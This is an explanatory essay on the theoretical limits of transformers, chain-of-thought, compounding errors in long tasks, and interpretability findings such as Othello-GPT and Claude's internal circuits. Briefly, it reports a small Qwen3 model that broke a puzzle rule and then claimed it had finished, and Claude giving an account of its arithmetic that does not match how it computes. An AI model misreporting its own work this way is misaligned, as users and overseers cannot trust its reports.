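In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied whether a single transformer layer can compose two functions. For example, a prompt might list every employee's manager, then every employee's home city, and end with the question "In which city does Ana's manager live?" A single layer has to collect information about the cities before it has identified Ana's manager. It can carry only a limited number of bits to the final position, so once the lists are long enough, it must sometimes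 give the wrong answer. A model with two layers can find the manager first and then the city.

They note that the result holds for one layer, shows only that the chance of error is above zero, and applies only when the lists are larger than the layer's parameters. They call such theorems "mere warnings". *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the idea to any fixed number of layers, L. A model with L layers can compose L functions in sequence only if the size of its vectors grows as a power of the input length, but with one more layer, far smaller vectors are enough. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a version of the two-function result for state-space models, a rival design that updates a running summary of the text, so the limit is not specific to attention.

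### One swap per line

Everything changes when the model may write before it answers. Given the original five swaps, it can write:

- Start: ball at 3.
- Swap 2 and 3: ball at 2.
- Swap 1 and 5: ball at 2.
- Swap 2 and 4: ball at 4.
- Swap 4 and 5: ball at 5.
- Swap 1 and 3: ball at 5.

To write each line, the model needs only the previous position and the next swap, which it can easily combine in one pass. A million swaps require a million lines, but no line is harder than the last. The answer is right as long as every line is correct.

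Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

| Written steps | What a fixed stack of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and at most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n |
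| About n | Every tracking task with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It includes sorting, route finding and solving linear equations, and theorists use it as a rough stand-in for what is feasible to compute.

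The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A transformer cannot overwrite its earlier output, so each new token records the symbol the machine wrote in one step and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the model adds up the past moves to get the head's position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how layers rescale their inputs.

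Given enough room to write, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly showed, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates.

Writing out the intermediate steps can take a lot of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical for many problems. Peng and colleagues proved that to compose functions repeatedly, a single-layer transformer needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least with the square root of the problem's size. By contrast, a person watching the cups doesn't need to put the ball's position into words after every swap.

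### More layers, or the same layers again

The pairing method suggests another solution, since it needs only a logarithmic number of rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can carry it out if its depth grows with log n. The transformer in the proof is *looped*, meaning that it passes its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly. Longer inputs get more passes, but the weights stay the same.

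An ordinary transformer can do the same job up to some maximum length, which Merrill and Sabharwal calculate. With 32 layers, a model can handle tracking tasks such as the cups for sequences of up to 107 tokens. With 80 layers, the maximum is about 440,000. These figures imply that every four extra layers double the length. By the same rule, GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for about seven million swaps if each swap took one token, although GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The theorem about fixed depth is still true, but for a model of that size it would start to matter only on inputs thousands of times longer than the model could read.

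Other ways of adding computation are less efficient for this problem. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, under the usual conjectures, solving it by widening a model's vectors would require the width to grow faster than any power of the input length n. With a chain of thought, the number of steps has to grow faster than log n. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds, without putting intermediate results into words. However, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a transformer that repeats a fixed block r times can compute no more than circuits whose depth grows in proportion to r.

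### From theorems to "no general intelligence"

Chen, Liang and Lin (2023) make the boldest use of this mathematics in *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*. They treat a language model as a universal circuit, which carries out any task from a description, here the prompt. They prove that a model whose size grows as a power of n cannot perform every basic operation, even on inputs much shorter than n, and that with fixed depth and log precision it cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity n. They conclude that such models are not general learners and that progress calls for designs beyond the transformer.

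Counting shows that any finite system must have some bound like the one on basic operations. A yes-or-no function of 60 bits assigns an answer to each of 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) inputs, and most such functions have no pattern that would shorten their description. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Even if each stored a hundred bits, a brain could not hold one typical function of this kind, let alone be ready to perform any of them on request. If "general" means able to compute every function, people are not general learners either. The bound on executing prompts depends instead on fixed depth. It is like the limit a person would face if asked for the output of a long program without being allowed to work through it.

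In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from the computation involved in running a model that language models and the agents built on them cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity or check whether such tasks were done correctly. They are right that one pass performs a limited number of operations, so if a task takes more than that, whatever the model produces in that pass is at best a lucky guess. The same is true of a person with ten seconds or a laptop with a fixed time limit. But the argument would cover agents in general only if their total computation were capped, and each token an agent writes adds another pass. An agent can also write a short program and leave the heavy computation to an ordinary processor. Sikka and Sikka do give a good reason to distrust a model's immediate answer to a question that takes a lot of computation.

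Some limits remain even with a chain of thought. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) call a sequence accessible if some prompt would make the model produce it. They prove that the longest accessible sequences grow only in proportion to the length of the prompt, and that beyond a certain length, the share of sequences that are accessible falls exponentially. Both results hold even with unlimited context and computing time. The predicted counts were within a factor of ten of the counts measured on real models, and the theory helps explain why models suddenly fail when copying very long strings.

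Part of this limit follows from counting prompts. If a model always chooses its top-scoring token, each prompt leads to exactly one output, so there cannot be more outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁴⁷ of all possible twenty-token sequences. The same holds for any deterministic program, however intelligent, because there are too few short inputs to produce every long output. Almost all of the missing sequences are gibberish. Meyer and colleagues' sharper bounds, which depend on details of the architecture, do show a weakness in exact copying that a simple program does not have, but reasoning rarely requires reciting an arbitrary string.

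### What training finds

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) describes an older experiment in which GPT-3 played a game with three cups and a ball. In one version, it read all the swaps and then immediately gave the final position. In another, it read all the swaps and then listed every intermediate position. It did best in a third version, where it wrote down the current position after each swap, and the advantage of this method grew with the number of swaps. Three cups are within TC⁰, so the theorems about five cups do not explain why GPT-3 had trouble answering at once. Its training had evidently not produced a reliable shortcut.

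In a more controlled test, Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on three tracking tasks, each with 60 possible states, and recorded how many layers a model needed to reach 90% accuracy. One task, which involved rearranging five objects, was NC¹-complete. On this task, longer sequences required more layers, as the theory predicts, while a recurrent network, which updates a memory after every token, needed only one layer at any length. But the transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences on a comparison task that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Either transformers cannot do everything in TC⁰, or a fixed-depth solution exists but is hard to learn.

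A model trained on short examples may learn a method that fails on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) analyses an idealised transformer meant to capture what carries over to longer inputs. In this idealised transformer, the amount of information that can pass from the first half of a text to the second grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Checking whether two long halves are identical requires far more, so the theory predicts that a model trained to do this on short strings will fail on long ones.

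However, a person does not always need to demonstrate the step-by-step solution. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, with the right training data, reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can lead a transformer to reason in steps.

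## Do small errors ruin long reasoning?

A chain of thought lets a transformer follow a million swaps of the cups, but only if every line is correct. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this condition dooms language models. They are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and build each on the ones before. He argues that such a model must drift into error, because its chance of still being correct shrinks exponentially as its output gets longer.

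### LeCun's formula

Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, that is about 0.7%. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces LeCun's posts making this argument. He wrote that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem, and that fixing it would require models that are fluent without being autoregressive.

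Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether trained models meet its two conditions, that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. LeCun openly acknowledges that he assumes independence. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slides as saying "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls a 2024 interview in which he called this a strong assumption.

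The formula works only if e is the rate of fatal errors, meaning errors after which no continuation can make the answer right. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54. No, 56" has made a mistake, but its answer can still be correct. A model's overall error rate may therefore be much higher than e.

Suppose both conditions hold anyway. Solving the formula for length gives the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s:

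H = ln s / ln(1 − e)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 500 correct steps | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 95% | 6,931 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to LeCun's. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the score on a single-step test, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Scores on short questions could therefore flatten while the length of the tasks a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

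### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They wanted a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so they put a small dictionary in the prompt that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they gave the model one word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

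The experiments tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which answered without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink, although at most four sizes were tested per family.

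Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and making the models larger didn't help. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

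So independence fails, but in a direction that makes LeCun's problem worse.

Qwen3 reasoning models with thinking switched on, however, were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when none were. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of plausible continuation, or because the set-up removed earlier chains of thought from the history, so the model had to work out each turn afresh. Keeping only the last few turns of the history also helped ordinary models. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped less, because they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

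Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not add more than six. With thinking, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. All of these models are now more than a year old.

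### The half-life of an agent

Adding up numbers is an artificial task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at AI agents doing mostly software and research-engineering tasks, which the evaluation group METR had sorted by how long each takes a person. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

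S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Here T is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which is fairly close given how noisy the data are. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

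He has since given up the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a standard curve from survival analysis that has one more parameter, k:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model, with a constant failure rate. If k is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls the longer the agent has lasted. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepts this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and puts the typical AI agent at about 0.6. With that value, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% at a constant rate. But very high reliability looks harder to reach, because the agent would achieve 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds at a constant rate.

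The data don't establish that agents repair their errors. As Ord had pointed out, a mixture of easier and harder tasks produces a falling average risk even if the risk within each task is constant. METR's curve has a different shape and fits about as well as Hamilton's. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests another reading, in which a task's duration works like a chess player's rating. On that view, longer tasks are like stronger opponents, and agents may fail at them because they are harder rather than because they offer more chances to make a mistake.

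### The Illusion of Thinking

Puzzles make it possible to check every step. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely debated paper from Apple, gave reasoning models four of them, each of which the researchers could make gradually larger:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
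- **Checker Jumping:** make n red and n blue checkers in a row change places by sliding or jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry n actors and their n agents over a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

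Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on larger ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. They collapsed at four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and at three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). Near the collapse point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.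 Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was written largely by Claude Opus. The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Marcus used those errors to defend Apple in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper that people can’t stop talking about*. Some of the reply's objections were still sound.

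Lawsen was right about River Crossing. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also notes, and Apple had counted models as failing when they didn't solve these cases. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them. Dropping them did not change the main result, because the models were already failing with three pairs.

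The objection about output limits is weaker. At ten tokens a move, the 12-disk solution fits in 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks. He argues that they cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that models made illegal moves long before the end, with the first at around move 40 of 255 in the eight-disk puzzle.

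Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small trial they nearly always wrote a correct one. The models could evidently state the method, but they may have recalled it, since the program is a textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, and that using a tool well does not require understanding. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the model alone when even ChatGPT comes with a code interpreter. He is right if the question is what a working AI system can do.

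Apple's paper still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves. Sinha and colleagues treat this as a failure of execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake. This is a serious weakness, but it is far from a barrier to reasoning in general.

The results also don't fit LeCun's formula well. If e were constant, the first mistake in Tower of Hanoi should come at about the same move however many disks there are. But Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks and sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing it went wrong at about the fourth move, too early for *small* errors to have accumulated. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few larger versions of that puzzle in training.

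### A million moves

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a model failing to correct a mistake. A small Qwen3 model without thinking made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made another 40 moves without repairing the error, then wrote that it had finished.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a fresh call to the model for every move, so it never had a long history of earlier answers to imitate. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

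They also made the calls vote. For each move they collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each answer is right with probability p = 0.999 and the winning answer must lead by k = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be below one in 10⁴⁵⁰. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

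Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, with k set to 3. They discarded any reply that ran too long or broke the required format, since those were signs of confusion. Every move was correct, but one needed 18 rounds of voting, so some positions were much harder for the model than others.

Voting helped very little in Sinha and colleagues' running sums. One likely reason is that the votes were all based on the same history, including its errors, so they tended to be wrong together.

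Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy for its million-move solution, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. Their method also requires a task that splits into steps small enough for the model to get most of them right. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way.

### Errors that nobody can undo

LeCun assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired. Neither assumption holds in practice, but his argument fails because errors can be repaired, not because they are dependent. Dependence between errors can make a long task harder, as self-conditioning does, and voting works only if separate attempts are independent enough that they don't all make the same mistake.

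Suppose a model gets one step in 100 wrong, and a check catches and fixes 99% of those mistakes. Only one step in 10,000 then contains an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of completing 500 steps without one rises from 0.7% to 95%. If the quality of the check is fixed, the chance still falls as the task gets longer, reaching 50% at 6,931 steps, so LeCun could rightly answer that the check only makes e smaller. But checks can become stricter as tasks grow. Meyerson and colleagues, whose model still wrote one token at a time, give a formula showing that a slowly growing number of votes is enough to keep the chance of success high.

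LeCun's argument still applies when nothing catches an error in time. A model may have to answer before it can check its work, or an agent may do something it can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. A model may also give the same wrong answer on every attempt, so a vote among the attempts won't correct it. Open-ended work is difficult for a similar reason, since there is no simulator to test a doubtful step in a legal argument.

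## What do researchers find inside the models?

Getting a million moves right shows that a model can follow a strategy, but not whether anything inside it represents the disks and pegs. Block, and Piantadosi and Hill, thought that questions about intelligence and meaning depend on what happens between input and output. Researchers can examine this in a neural network. They can record every activation, which is a number the layers compute for a particular input, and they can change these numbers while the network runs.

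### Reading a fact, then changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that the subject of "The dogs behind the gate" is plural. She runs thousands of sentences through it and saves the activation vector x at the last word of each. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from x alone whether the subject is singular or plural. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

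p = softmax(Wx)

W is a matrix that the probe learns, and p holds the probability of each answer. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain the information.

Even when a probe finds information in a layer's output, the model may not use it. The output keeps traces of the input sentence, and a powerful probe can compute the information from those traces by itself.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information in x. The researcher changes x so that it matches a singular subject, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether "barks" has become more likely than "bark". She makes this prediction before the edit, so the result can contradict it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) explains that the edit must also be selective, because an edit that damages everything will change the output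 too. Researchers commonly check this by making random edits of the same size and seeing whether they have the same effect. Even a successful intervention shows only that the model uses the information for the output tested.

### A board that the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

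In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was given the name of the square played at each move, but not the rules. On new games, its top choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They then chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the model was not repeating games it had memorised.

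Researchers trained probes to predict from Othello-GPT's internal activations whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. A two-layer probe reading the seventh layer got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong on a network with random weights. Always guessing "empty" would get 47% wrong, so a probe can extract some information about the board even from a network that cannot play.

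To test whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted, and α is the size of the step. They repeated the edit in the following layers and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No such position had appeared in the model's training, so the model must have been computing legal moves from the board represented in its activations.

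Linear probes had done badly, with errors above 20%, because Li and colleagues had looked for "black" and "white". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the network instead encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", which swap with every turn. With those labels, a linear probe can read the board from the network's activations, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to change a disc in the network's representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

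### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Othello-GPT is a tiny model trained on one game. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that approximates Claude with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, and checked the resulting diagram by altering activity inside Claude itself.

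One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer can't reliably do this kind of two-step lookup on long lists. Claude did it in one pass through its many layers, without writing "Texas". A shortcut that skips Texas ran alongside the two-step route, so Claude was partly reasoning and partly recalling.

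The researchers also gave Claude the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit". In 25 other poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time. Piantadosi and Hill had only guessed that models plan implicitly, but here Claude did plan, though only for one line.

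Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose examples where the method worked, and they say that even in these cases it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The results show that such mechanisms exist in a language model, but not how often a model relies on them.

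### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other determines that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which is not how it had learned to add.

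Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar patchwork in four older models, including Meta's Llama3-8B. They identified the most important neurons by replacing activations from one arithmetic problem with those from another and seeing how the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right. Many followed a simple rule. When the model computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular last digit. The model gives the correct answer, 158, because many neurons each raise its probability slightly.

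The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. Switching off every neuron for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the sums where that rule applied, and by less on other sums. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general algorithm or memorised answers. It makes mistakes where column addition would not, even on numbers below 1,000. The model had more relevant rules for the sums it got wrong than for those it got right, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly too small.

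*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) is more flattering to the models. It reports that three mid-sized models stored numbers as points on a helix, a spiral in which numbers with the same last digit line up, and added them with a "Clock" algorithm, which works much as a clock hand moves round a dial. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that periodic patterns like this are only part of a larger mechanism. The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest, since a rule about last digits is also periodic. How widely the mechanism works matters more than what it is called, because a store of remembered sums would not transfer to other kinds of text. In Claude, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active on tables of astronomical measurements and on journal citations, where volume number and founding year together give the year of publication.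 Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed one predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

Nikankin and colleagues also point out that their models read a number such as 226 as one token. People add in columns because they can see the digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method.

### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence against world models comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The model trained on shortest routes found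 the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. For all three models, nearly every predicted turn was legal.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues show why with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

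So they devised a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a true map should accept the same continuations after both. A perfect score is 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on routes with simulated traffic 0.05, and the one trained on random walks 0.50. They also drew the street map implied by thousands of the random-walk model's rides. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that Manhattan does not have. A map drawn from correct directions, with errors added at the model's error rate, was much cleaner, so occasional errors could not explain the flaws in the model's map.

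Then they added detours, sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. This table gives the share of rides that still reached the destination by legal turns:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

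Vafa and colleagues found that general-purpose language models can solve problems without seeming to understand them consistently. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, at least 90% of the time, when the taxi was there. In 200 test cases, they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, next to its goal. The model then chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% after random edits and never without an edit. The model also had what they call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed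 it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

Beckmann and colleagues blame crowding for how bad the rides looked despite the good map. The model fits more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their patterns overlap. Training rides started 9 moves from their goal, but test rides typically started 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, when the taxi was still far from its goal, the signal for its position weakened, and the pattern for another intersection could become stronger. The model then made a turn that was legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. In every pair of routes they checked, including 94 pairs that had failed the stricter test, the activations showed the correct shared intersection after both routes.

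Strengthening the position signal throughout the ride raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on rides with adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. These gains support the diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed.

Their reply holds for only one of the three models. In the two trained on shortest routes, the same test worked for only 13% and 17% of intersections. Those two models encoded direction but hardly any map, so Vafa and colleagues were right about them. The random-walk model and the shortest-route model with imitated traffic had the same architecture, with 48 layers of the same width. They differed in their training data, and shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn.

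### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model's knowledge carries over to new tasks. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means a perfect fit). Newton's law says that the force F between a sun and a planet depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

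F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

They trained the model further on examples of this force and searched for the formula that best fitted its new predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They took a transformer trained on 20 million games and trained it further on small, made-up tasks that depended only on the board. The earlier training did not help it treat identical boards alike. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a transformer starting from random weights. Models often confused different boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues write that the models recovered "enough of" the board to know which moves were legal. This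 doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose edits showed only that Othello-GPT uses its board to choose moves, not that it can use the board for other tasks, such as counting the discs along the edge.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the orbit result. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated starting vector, so it had to learn in training that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. The paper reports that it never fully learned which bins were close together, and without reliable distances it was unlikely to find a law that depends on them. The researchers then trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with a little noise to make them robust to their own errors. A transformer given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. It had learned something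 like Johannes Kepler's laws, which describe orbits without explaining them. A transformer given only two positions encoded the force with an R² of 0.999.

There is a mathematical reason for the switch. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and acceleration is force divided by mass. A model that sees two positions has to work out something like the force to predict the third, but a model that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and follow it round. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they showed that the force was present without testing whether the model used it, although this equation makes it likely. They also found that the ellipse method gave better long-range predictions. The transformer had no trouble representing force. Training for accurate prediction simply favoured a different method.

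### Noticing a planted thought

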